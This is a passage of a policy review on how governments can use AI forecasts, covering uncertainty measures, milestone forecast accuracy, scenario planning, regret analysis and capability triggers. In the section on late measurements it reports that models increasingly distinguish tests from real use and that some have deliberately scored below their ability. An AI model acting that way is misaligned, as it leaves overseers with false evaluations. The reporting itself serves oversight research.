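Narayanan and Kapoor would have policymakers disregard these probabilities. Lohn (2026) would keep them but ask experts for more. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), he argues that a single probability mixes up randomness and ignorance.

In Lohn's example, someone has seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six faces has a star, so the *belief* in rolling a star, meaning the strength of the evidence for it, is 1/6. As many as four faces could have one, so the *plausibility*, meaning what is left after ruling out the known blanks, is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is due entirely to ignorance, and looking at the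 other three faces would close it.

More generally, an expert divides 100% between certainty that an event will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Then

belief = *C*, plausibility = *C* + *I*, probability = *C*/(*C* + *N*).

An expert who says 25% may have a belief in the event of *C* = 0.25, a belief against it of *N* = 0.75 and no ignorance. Another may give the same figure with *C* = 0.001, *N* = 0.003 and ignorance of *I* = 0.996, and so know almost nothing. Even the two groups in Karger's project, who put the chance of extinction at 25% and 0.1%, could have had the same belief in it. If *C* were 0.0005 for both, *N* would be 0.0015 for the worried group and 0.4995 for the sceptics. They would then disagree only about how strong the evidence against extinction is. Nobody asked them the questions that would test this, and Lohn thinks their arguments suggest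 that their beliefs in extinction differed too.

An official might combine such numbers as in this example, which uses two hypothetical experts from Lohn, one 15% and the other 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If each treats the rest as evidence that it won't, multiplying their figures gives 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 for agreement that it will happen and 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 for agreement that it won't. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Yager's rule, one way to combine such evidence, counts conflict as ignorance, so belief that the catastrophe will happen is 3% and plausibility is 3% + 29%, or 32%.

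An official with an action threshold of 10%, like the one in the power grid example, cannot decide from this range alone. At 3%, spending 2 billion to protect the grid would lose 1.4 billion on average, and at 32% it would gain 4.4 billion. These sums treat belief and plausibility as the lowest and highest possible probabilities, which Lohn warns is not always right when experts conflict. An official who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view of what governments owe people might act only when belief exceeds the threshold, while one more worried about irreversible harm might act as soon as plausibility does. If there is time, it may be better to fund research that narrows the gap between belief and plausibility.

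The answer also depends on how an analyst interprets and combines the experts' statements. Dempster's rule, an alternative to Yager's, removes the conflict and scales up what remains, so belief becomes 0.03/0.71, or 4.2%.

| What the experts' other 85% and 80% represent | Combining rule | Belief | Plausibility | With a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% | Act |
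| Evidence against catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% | Unclear |
| Evidence against catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% | Don't act |
| Evidence against catastrophe, from experts who are only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% | Unclear |

A simple average of the two experts' estimates is 17.5%, which would justify acting. Dempster's rule gives a much lower figure than either expert because it counts their views as independent evidence against catastrophe. That makes little sense if both have read the same articles, and for such cases Lohn suggests a method closer to averaging. He accepts that the variety of methods and their sometimes strange results are an important shortcoming. He also warns that belief and plausibility are still attempts to put numbers on the unknowable, and that experts have had less practice with them than with probabilities.

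Lohn's practical advice, which doesn't depend on any of these rules, is that after asking how likely a risk is, officials should ask how strong the evidence is for it and against it. The answers won't always favour caution about regulation. Lohn points out that great ignorance produces alarmingly high plausibilities, which may lead to more aggressive policies. He also notes that the researchers who ran the extinction surveys have since called for more weight on alternatives to probability, including these.

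### Which objections apply to capability milestones

In the new preface, Narayanan and Kapoor write that the problem they describe is specific to existential risk, and that it is good to be quantitative about forecasts. Narayanan advises the Institute's LEAP panel, which he considers extremely valuable. In the original essay, they also say that forecasts of AI milestones are more achievable and meaningful than forecasts of extinction.

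Most of the objections to extinction forecasts are weaker for forecasts of AI capability milestones. Earlier models' test scores provide a reference class for the next model's scores, though not a very good one for AGI. A modeller can also extrapolate from a measured trend. Milestones with a 20% or 50% chance are common enough for forecasts of them to be scored, and many of these forecasts can be checked within a few years, so a forecaster can build a relevant record.

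A government still needs justification, but how much depends on what it wants to do. Narayanan and Kapoor accept weaker grounds for preparing for economic disruption than for stopping AI development. They also want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, and say that officials should ignore surveys that only add up researchers' answers. LEAP, by contrast, asks experts to explain their forecasts. In its first three surveys, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation, according to Murphy and colleagues.

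Even a clearly defined milestone may miss what officials care about. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. More than 1,300 forecasters put the chance at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with that estimate, but the resolution criteria require only good results in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They think the forecast matters little for policy because exam results can't even show whether AI will replace workers. They would prefer forecasts of effects, such as changes in the labour market or military spending on AI, though they admit these are harder to define and measure.

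### How accurate the milestone forecasts have been

In late 2025 LEAP asked experts how well the best AI model would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected it to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure of 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

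But the test is small. A reader commenting on the Institute's article pointed out that the test had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems, so they were off by about three. The four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The reader concluded that AI as a whole had improved less than the new score suggested. But the experts had been asked to forecast the best single model's score, and they underestimated it.

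A similar thing happened in spring 2026 with forecasts of METR's time horizon at 80% success. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. By 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the Mythos preview had reached 3 hours 6 minutes, which passed the public's forecast and nearly matched the other two with, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted, more than seven months of 2026 remaining.

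The 2022 tournament gives a longer view. Participants had estimated the chances of four AI results that models had reached by 2025:

| Result | Chance given by domain experts | Chance given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
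| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Four unlikely results in the same direction suggest that the forecasters were too pessimistic about AI progress. They are weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because the same improvement in language models led to all four. The forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, however, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

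Individual experts and superforecasters did no better on the tournament's resolved questions than two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the many questions about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of the participants' answers was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but still no more accurate than continuing the trend. An official who gets a panel's median should therefore also ask for a trend extrapolation, and for an explanation if the two differ widely.

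Forecasters outside the panels have made the opposite error and overestimated AI progress. *2025 in AI predictions* records one prediction that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, by the end of 2025. The highest score it cites is 37.2%, by Gemini 3 Pro. The AI Futures Project has admitted that *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. Because forecasters have erred in both directions, officials can't correct the forecasts by shifting every date by the same amount.

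The forecasters' best reply is that people know about these errors because milestone forecasts can be scored. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the most accurate panellists and see what else they believe, which is feasible because panellists disagreed widely. A quarter of superforecasters expected a LiveCodeBench score of at least 60% by 2030, nearly twice the experts' median. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) also reports on an analysis of about a million questions and contracts, in which pooled forecasts generally matched how often events happened. However, the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, where officials most need them to be good.

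### How much the dates move

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the Metaculus median date for a general AI system moved nine months earlier. Changes in who answers could explain some of that, but individual forecasters have also moved their dates, in both directions. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* found that forecasters' dates generally moved earlier in 2023 and 2024 and later in 2025, when Benjamin Todd was the only person tracked who moved his earlier. Everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

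Forecasters reply that they should revise their forecasts when the evidence changes. But a good forecaster should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because someone who expects to move their date earlier next month should move it now. Long runs of revisions in the same direction therefore suggest that forecasters are reacting too slowly, while revisions in both directions may be responses to mixed news.

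Forecasters' confidence also deserves some suspicion. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave slightly earlier dates and said that better models and evidence had made its forecasters somewhat more confident. In November, METR's report on Anthropic led them to revise their dates again.

LEAP's panel has been steadier. In 2025 and again nine months later, it rated the impact AI would have by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, among people who answered both times, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of participants changed their rating by no more than one level. But stable forecasts can still be wrong, as the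 benchmark results show.

### When a vote share became a probability

Even an accurate and stable forecast can mislead officials if its publisher describes it wrongly. LEAP's first report in November 2025 said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI would write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and do years of research in days or weeks. But the survey had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each of three scenarios, describing slow, moderate and rapid progress, as the best match at the end of 2030.

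Those answers are vote shares. As Bouchard pointed out, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The chance could be 70% or 90%. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far a vote share could be from a probability. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance, and that the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. The chance that the panel will choose "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%.

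The best prediction of the vote share depends on how the Institute scores it. In titotal's example, an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance should predict a share of about 35% if the score uses squared errors, as the Institute's did, but about 20% if it uses absolute errors. Few people would work this out in the middle of a long survey, and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading the question, so nobody can be sure what the 23% measures.

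The Institute corrected the report by early December. It now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. The Institute's researchers defended the question, arguing that they can count votes and reward accurate forecasts even if people still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed. Karger added that the question separates a stubborn expert's own view from what that expert thinks others will say. He also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, because each had other evidence behind it. titotal accepted that, but noted that only a few of the report's 18 questions were about AI progress in general and that the Institute had cited this question twice in its announcement.

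Bouchard also argued that the survey may have led people to expect too much, because its scenarios included no option for near-stagnation. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load dishwashers in some homes. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covered slower progress too, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

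Summaries can mislead even when the question is clear. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment complained about the Institute's blog post on a later survey, which asked when AI would beat superforecasters on a forecasting test. Good Judgment said the post left out nuance that was in the full report. Officials are more likely to see the blog post than the report.

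To avoid repeating the vote-share problem, titotal suggests asking experts directly for the probability of rapid progress, then asking how the panel will vote. Only the answer about the vote can be scored, but a policymaker would want the direct answer.

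## The case for plans and triggers that do not depend on a date

The LEAP panel and the AI Futures Project would disagree about the date of AGI even if survey questions were better. Some researchers therefore advise governments to choose plans that make sense for most of the dates forecasters give, rather than look for the right one. One way is to treat forecasts as descriptions of futures that a government should be ready for. Another is to replace the date with a capability trigger, a measured AI ability that sets off a response agreed beforehand.

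### Preparing for a range of futures

Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, or for another attack like that of 11 September 2001, without first agreeing how likely either is, because both could happen and would do great harm. Sarma and colleagues want governments to use AGI forecasts in the same way. Agencies would write contingency plans for several AI futures, including one in which AGI arrives within a few years, and would spend less time arguing over precise probabilities.

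Forecasts still help policymakers decide which futures to plan for. Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power and investment, and the general shift towards earlier predicted dates, fairly robust signals, but they put little weight on predictions of a particular year. They say it makes little practical difference whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2030, but for some decisions it matters a lot. For example, a law that binds AI developers from 2029 would be in time if AGI arrived in 2030 but too late if it arrived in 2027.

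Planning around one forecast date may also help make the forecast come true. Sarma and colleagues point to Moore's Law, which began as an observation about how fast chips were improving. The chip industry then used it as a shared timetable, and firms expected to lose to their rivals if they fell behind. Optimistic AI forecasts could have a similar effect by attracting money and talent.

The RAND review argues for planning by scenario, but it has no data on whether officials who plan this way make better decisions. The RAND team describes the review as a synthesis of public literature, not original research. Language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and later Claude Opus 4.5) did the primary drafting from the lead researcher's outlines, and the team checked and revised the text. The drafts contained factual errors and cited some papers that did not exist, so each co-author went through every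 reference before publication. The team noticed no consistent bias in the errors but accepts that the models may share blind spots.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in the *International AI Safety Report*, which they wrote with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. They make no specific policy recommendations, but they call contingency planning across multiple scenarios essential. Their reason is what they call the evidence dilemma. If governments act early, they may be stuck with measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected. The report includes four scenarios for 2030, all of them plausible, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD):

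| Scenario | What AI systems can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly do some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants on a computer, but learn new skills poorly | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks that take a person a month, under high-level direction | Moore's Law |
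| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, though not at most physical ones | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD's four scenarios cover a wider range than RAND's, because Sarma and colleagues largely assume that AI will keep improving and do not develop a scenario in which it stagnates. But the OECD doesn't assign probabilities to its scenarios, so a finance ministry that accepts all four still doesn't know how to divide its money among them.

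Scenarios also go out of date. Bengio and colleagues used evidence from before December 2025, when AI could complete half-hour software tasks with 80% success. They calculated that if the task length kept doubling every seven months, AI could complete projects lasting hours by 2027 or 2028. METR's estimate for the Mythos preview had already passed three hours by May 2026. This suggests that a government should review its scenarios more than once a year. It does not show that AI can already complete projects lasting hours, because METR's tasks are tidier than real software projects, as Bengio and colleagues warn.

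### Which policies depend on timing

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. They recommend some policies regardless of the date, such as hiring technical experts, learning to evaluate AI systems and setting up forums for international coordination. Other policies, such as strict safety requirements in the near term, make sense only if AGI is close, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it is not.

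Sarma and colleagues argue that security policy should respond to what AI systems have shown they can do. A model that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it yet, so governments need to test models before release. They advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a missing safeguard could do far more harm than building a testing laboratory too early. Their security policy therefore still depends on a date, which they deliberately choose to be cautious.

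Sarma and colleagues favour funding innovation whatever the date because research programmes and computing centres take years to build and are expensive to stop and restart. Waiting for changes in the labour market before acting is riskier, because retraining schemes and portable benefits (which workers keep when they change employer) can take years to legislate. A government that starts only when people lose their jobs will be too late to help many of them. Sarma and colleagues also concede that if AI suddenly automates a lot of office work, comparable new jobs may not appear in time for retraining to help.

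People who want governments to plan for AI milestones arriving early often argue that preparing too late could be disastrous, while preparing too early only means paying sooner for experts and laboratories that are useful anyway. Sarma and colleagues reply that early regulation has harms that are harder to see. Rules can favour large firms over start-ups and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that were never attempted. An official who considers only the worst case could justify almost any precaution.

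One approach is to prefer measures that are useful in every scenario. This is good advice for cheap measures, such as training a few dozen evaluators. It helps less with a licensing law, which could prevent great harm if AGI comes soon but do some damage if it doesn't.

### Comparing plans without agreed probabilities

Deep uncertainty means that the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the causal model or the value of the outcomes. Robust decision making is a method for such cases, which Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set out for RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts start with several possible plans instead of a forecast. They test each plan against many futures, usually with a computer model, and look for the conditions in which it fails. Then they change the plan, or choose signs that would warn of those conditions,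 and test it again with the people who have to decide. They aim for a robust plan, which does acceptably well across many futures though it may be best in none.

A common way to compare plans is by their regret, the difference between a plan's result in a given future and the best result any of the plans would have achieved in that future. In this invented example, a milestone arrives early (before 2028), in the middle period (2028 to 2039) or late. The government can impose strict mandates on AI developers now, build the capacity to test models and respond to crises, or wait. Each cell gives the plan's score, with its regret in brackets.

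| Plan | Early | Middle | Late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandates now | 10 (0) | 4 (1) | −6 (10) | 10 |
| Build capacity | 6 (4) | 5 (0) | 2 (2) | 4 |
| Wait | −10 (20) | 1 (4) | 4 (0) | 20 |

Building capacity has the smallest maximum regret, 4, although it is the best plan only in the middle period. Its worst score, 2, is also better than the worst score of any other plan. An official could choose it for either reason without asking a forecaster for a probability.

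But suppose the official becomes fairly sure that the milestone will come early. Let *p* be the probability of early arrival, and divide the rest equally between middle and late. The expected scores are then

mandates: 10*p* + ½(1 − *p*)(4 − 6) = 11*p* − 1

capacity: 6*p* + ½(1 − *p*)(5 + 2) = 2.5*p* + 3.5.

Mandates have the higher expected score once *p* exceeds 4.5/8.5, or about 53%. An official who gave early arrival a 90% chance but still chose capacity because of its low maximum regret would give up a lot of expected benefit to guard against late arrival.

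The 53% threshold assumes an equal split of the remaining probability between the middle and late periods. If all of it went to the middle period, mandates would be better once the probability of an early milestone exceeded 20%. If all of it went to the late period, mandates would be better only above 67%. So however the official divides the remaining probability, capacity has the higher expected score below 20% and mandates have the higher expected score above 67%. The official needs a more detailed forecast only when the probability of an early milestone is between those two figures.

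Robust planning reduces an official's need for a probability but does not remove it. If the official again treats LEAP's and the AI Futures Project's milestones as roughly the same, LEAP's figure of well under 20% is low enough to favor capacity over mandates, but the Project's 35–65% could favor either. For example, if three-quarters of the remaining probability falls in the middle period, mandates are better above 41%, which is within that range.

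The results also depend on which plans the analyst compares. Suppose someone proposes a crash programme that would score 18 if the milestone came early, −10 in the middle period and −20 if it came late. Its maximum regret is 24, so nobody using this rule would choose it. But including it raises the best early score from 10 to 18, which increases capacity's maximum regret to 12. Mandates now have the smallest maximum regret, at 10, so the rule selects a different plan because of an option that the official rejects. Officials should therefore ask who drew up the list of plans as well as who estimated the scores.

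The method is more useful for improving the plans. The government might build capacity and pass mandates that take effect only if AI reaches a stated capability. If this combination scored 8, 5 and 1 in the original example, its maximum regret would be 3, lower than any plan's in the table.

### Using capabilities as triggers

Mandates triggered by a capability are a form of if-then commitment, a promise to take certain measures if AI reaches a stated threshold. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a company that would tighten its security, restrict access and monitor use in real time if it found that its model could meaningfully help novices make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Nobody has to predict when the model will reach that level, because the commitment works the same way whether it happens in 2027 or 2040.

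Somebody still has to decide which capability is dangerous enough to count. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguished three kinds of threshold that governments and companies might use:

- A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, applies stricter rules to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.
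- A capability threshold is something the model can do.
- A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given harm may be. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

Compute is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to select models for closer examination. Since then, companies have found ways to improve models by giving them more computing power while they answer, which Bengio and colleagues warn could make thresholds for training compute less effective. The public cares about risk, but it is very hard to estimate. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and base most decisions on capabilities.

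To set a capability trigger, a regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps how AI could lead to harm, including who would misuse the model and what else they would need. Finally, it works out what level of capability would make the risk too high and which safeguards would bring it back down.

The epidemic forecasts that Williams, Righetti and colleagues collected provide an example. Suppose a regulator decides that AI may not raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic by more than half a percentage point. The influenza capability raised the median expert's estimate by 0.95 points, above the limit. With jailbreak protection and mandatory DNA screening, the increase was only 0.1 points. The regulator could therefore require both measures before AI enables non-experts to make the virus.

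This calculation uses no date, but it relies on experts' estimates of the probability of a rare catastrophe, the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor distrust most. If experts had overstated the increase twofold, the influenza capability would have stayed just within the limit. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that risk estimates should inform thresholds but not determine them. They also warn that a company that needs a low estimate to release a model has a reason to produce one.

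Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are still worth having. A company that decides in advance how much risk is acceptable will find it harder to justify accepting more once it has a finished model to sell. Risk thresholds also let people compare dangers. If a company sets capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons without estimating the risk of either, it may tolerate far more danger in one field than in the other. Koessler and colleagues noticed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was, which can make thresholds too strict.

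### What companies did with thresholds

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI developers promised to publish thresholds above which they would consider severe risks intolerable unless mitigated. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. But these frameworks typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike the rules for aviation or nuclear power.

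The companies' thresholds also differ widely, according to a comparison by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks refers to a moderately skilled attacker who can use AI to find valuable new software vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them. One of the start-up Magic's tests is whether its model cuts an expert's cost of finding such vulnerabilities at least tenfold. Meta starts from outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's. Jackson and colleagues also object that many thresholds have little evidence behind them.

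They propose estimating the risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked events and conditions that shows how the probability of each depends on the others. They try this on phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving away passwords or money. AI can write more convincing messages, tailor them to their targets and send more of them, and the network can represent each of these effects separately. Analysts can update the estimate when new evidence arrives. The method still uses probabilities, but for smaller questions that researchers can measure, such as how often people fall for AI-written messages.

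A commitment may also depend on what competitors do. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, point out that Anthropic's policy of February 2026 makes any slowdown conditional on its rivals taking verifiable measures. They argue that only governments can make companies' commitments consistent, check them and enforce them. To do this, governments need staff and powers in place before anyone crosses a threshold.

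### Working out what a government must be able to do

Mengesha and colleagues therefore start their planning from the response. Many governments instead rank risks by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the highest on the list. An influenza pandemic topped the United Kingdom's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations had not allowed for COVID-19's spread by people without symptoms. Britain's national assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those with a yearly likelihood below one in 100,000. An official who thinks an AI catastrophe is a decade away could not include it in that assessment.

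In capability-based planning, which governments already use in defence and homeland security, planners identify the capabilities a government would need across many different crises, such as the power to cut off an AI system's computing supply. Mengesha and colleagues applied it to four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They varied the scenarios within each kind by combining three yes-or-no features. The cyber scenarios, for example, differ in whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts without human approval.

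The researchers listed 65 capabilities that a government might need. For each scenario, they asked whether each capability would be useful, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also scored how well it would work and how much harm it would do to others. An official can then apply different rules to the same answers, such as counting every capability that helps without doing much harm, or only those that matter in the very worst cases.

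In a pilot, the team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities and judged that governments would generally have to prepare 12 of them in advance. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so a government that lacked any one of those 12 might fail to contain the crisis. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But under a rule that counted only capabilities able to change the course of the crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, compared with 32% for containing an AI system already in use.

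If that agreement between rules holds up, a government could start on coordination before it has settled how much risk to accept. Mengesha and colleagues suggest naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking its contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators. Neither step costs much. But the researchers treat their rankings as an illustration, because they did the rating themselves, without officials or a panel of outside experts, and assessed each capability at most twice.

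The choice of scenarios also brings probabilities back into this method. The researchers give every scenario the same weight, so a danger that appears in ten scenarios counts ten times as much as one that appears once. They mention a set of 15 American planning scenarios that skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards terrorist attacks because 12 of them concerned terrorism. They also admit that their method shows which capabilities a government should have, but not when it should pay for them.

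### Disputed triggers

Sarma and colleagues advise against treating capabilities as tripwires that automatically set off a response. They say that AI has passed professional exams and come close to the maximum score on tests meant to stay hard for years, but that no single milestone has led to a dramatic change in policy. They attribute this partly to the fact that it is hard to define a threshold in advance and to agree on its importance once AI reaches it. The right response may also depend on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

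This record is weak evidence against triggers, however, because governments had not agreed beforehand what they would do when those milestones were reached. Sarma and colleagues themselves want triggers for reviewing plans. Officials would revisit any plan that assumes AGI is far away if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or automated more than half of AI research. A review commits nobody to a particular response, which makes it easier to agree on but also easier to ignore. As an intermediate measure, crossing a threshold could oblige a company to inform the regulator or run further tests, as Koessler and colleagues suggest.

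People can disagree about whether AI has reached even a carefully worded threshold. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. At the time, Anthropic's threshold referred to a model that could significantly enhance or automate "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". One official could argue that the model had clearly reached this threshold because it did most of the work, while another could object that spying isn't destruction and that people still directed the campaign.

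Several developers faced a similar problem with their weapons thresholds in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that the companies added safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that their new models had reached the threshold, or that further tests would show they had. This changed the trigger from "the model can do this" to "we are not sure enough that it can't". A government that adopts the second trigger has to decide how sure it needs to be that a model lacks the capability, which is again a question about probability.

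### Late measurements and slow responses

A trigger works only if someone notices that AI has reached it. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have scored below their ability. Leading companies also have internal models more capable than the ones they sell, so a government that tests only public models will learn of new capabilities late. Tests can also lead to the opposite error, because high scores often overstate how useful or dangerous a model is in practice.

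Infrequent testing lengthens the delay. Suppose a government sets a trigger at a time horizon of eight hours but checks only once a year. If AI reaches eight hours just after a check, the horizon at the next check will be about 26 hours if it doubles every seven months, or about 86 hours if it doubles every three and a half months.

The longer the response takes, the earlier the trigger has to come, and choosing an early trigger requires a forecast. Imagine that AI becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of a person's work. The government needs three months to confirm that AI has reached the trigger and 24 months to prepare its response, so it must set the trigger 27 months ahead of the danger. With a doubling time of *d* months, the trigger should be at

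160/2^(27/*d*) hours.

If the doubling time is seven months, the trigger should be 11 hours, but if it is three and a half months, the trigger should be 46 minutes. METR's estimate in May 2026 was 3 hours 6 minutes, which lies between the two, so the government could still wait at the slower rate but should already have begun at the faster one. This government doesn't need to know when the danger will arrive, but it can't choose the trigger without predicting how fast AI will improve. It might do better to use a forecast as the trigger, as some aid agencies do when they release money before a predicted flood.

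The same problem affects the plan to build capacity in the regret example. Its score of 6 for early arrival assumes that the capacity will be ready in time. If the milestone arrived while the laboratories were half-built and the score fell below zero, the plan's maximum regret would exceed 10 and mandates would become the safer choice. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend would not be finished on the shortest credible timelines, and they advise starting immediately with those that governments can complete quickly.

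*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI developers, between safety research that could take many years to pay off and "anytime" measures that a developer can apply whenever it needs them. The paper treats AGI before 2030 as plausible, so it concludes that developers must have an anytime approach ready. A government's equivalents might include emergency powers already in law and staff who have practised using them.

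Such preparation also makes a trigger less dependent on the forecast. If the government with the 24-month response did most of the work beforehand and could respond in six months, it would need only nine months' warning. The trigger would then be 66 hours with the slower growth and 27 hours with the faster, a difference of about 2.4 times instead of more than 14. METR's latest estimate would be well below both.

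## Whether forecasts have changed government decisions

Officials can receive a forecast of AGI without acting on it, so evidence that a government used one comes in four levels. Officials may have read the forecast or heard someone present it. They may have cited it in a document. It may have changed the options they considered, for example by leading them to add an emergency power that nobody had proposed. Or it may have changed their decision. Only a change in the options or the decision counts as uptake.

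A forecast can affect government at several levels, from being read to changing a decision, and each is harder to document than the last. A remark in an interview can show that a minister read a forecast, and a footnote can show that a civil servant cited it. To show that it changed the options officials considered, a researcher needs drafts or minutes from before and after it arrived. To show that it changed the decision, the researcher also needs some reason to think that officials would otherwise have chosen differently. A forecast can also be useful without changing anything, if it confirms that officials should carry on as before.

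### Forecasting for American intelligence agencies

In 2010 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, opened a prediction market on the government's classified network. People in a prediction market trade shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that pays $1 when North Korea tests a nuclear weapon sells for 60 cents, the traders put the chance at about 60%. The agencies' market used points instead of money and collected an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. Its funding ran out in 2020.

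IARPA also paid for a public tournament from 2011 to 2015, in which research teams competed to produce the most accurate forecasts from large groups of volunteers. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It trained its forecasters, put them in teams and gave more weight to the superforecasters' predictions.

Comparing the market's accuracy with that of ordinary intelligence analysis is difficult because intelligence reports seldom state probabilities as numbers. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) posted 99 forecasts from 41 reports as questions on the market. Five experienced analysts who had not written the reports then read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. With outcomes scored as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the market's probabilities were off by 0.302 on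 average, and the reports' implied probabilities by 0.416.

Later news probably doesn't explain the market's advantage. Traders could have benefited from it, since the questions were usually posted at least a month after the reports came out, but the advantage was largest where that delay was shortest.

Neither source was well calibrated:

| Stated or implied probability | Reports: number of events | Share that happened | Market: number of events | Share that happened |
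|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 19 | 21% | 33 | 3% |
| 20–40% | 29 | 3% | 35 | 11% |
| 40–60% | 22 | 9% | 10 | 30% |
| 60–80% | 24 | 33% | 15 | 27% |
| 80–100% | 5 | 60% | 6 | 100% |

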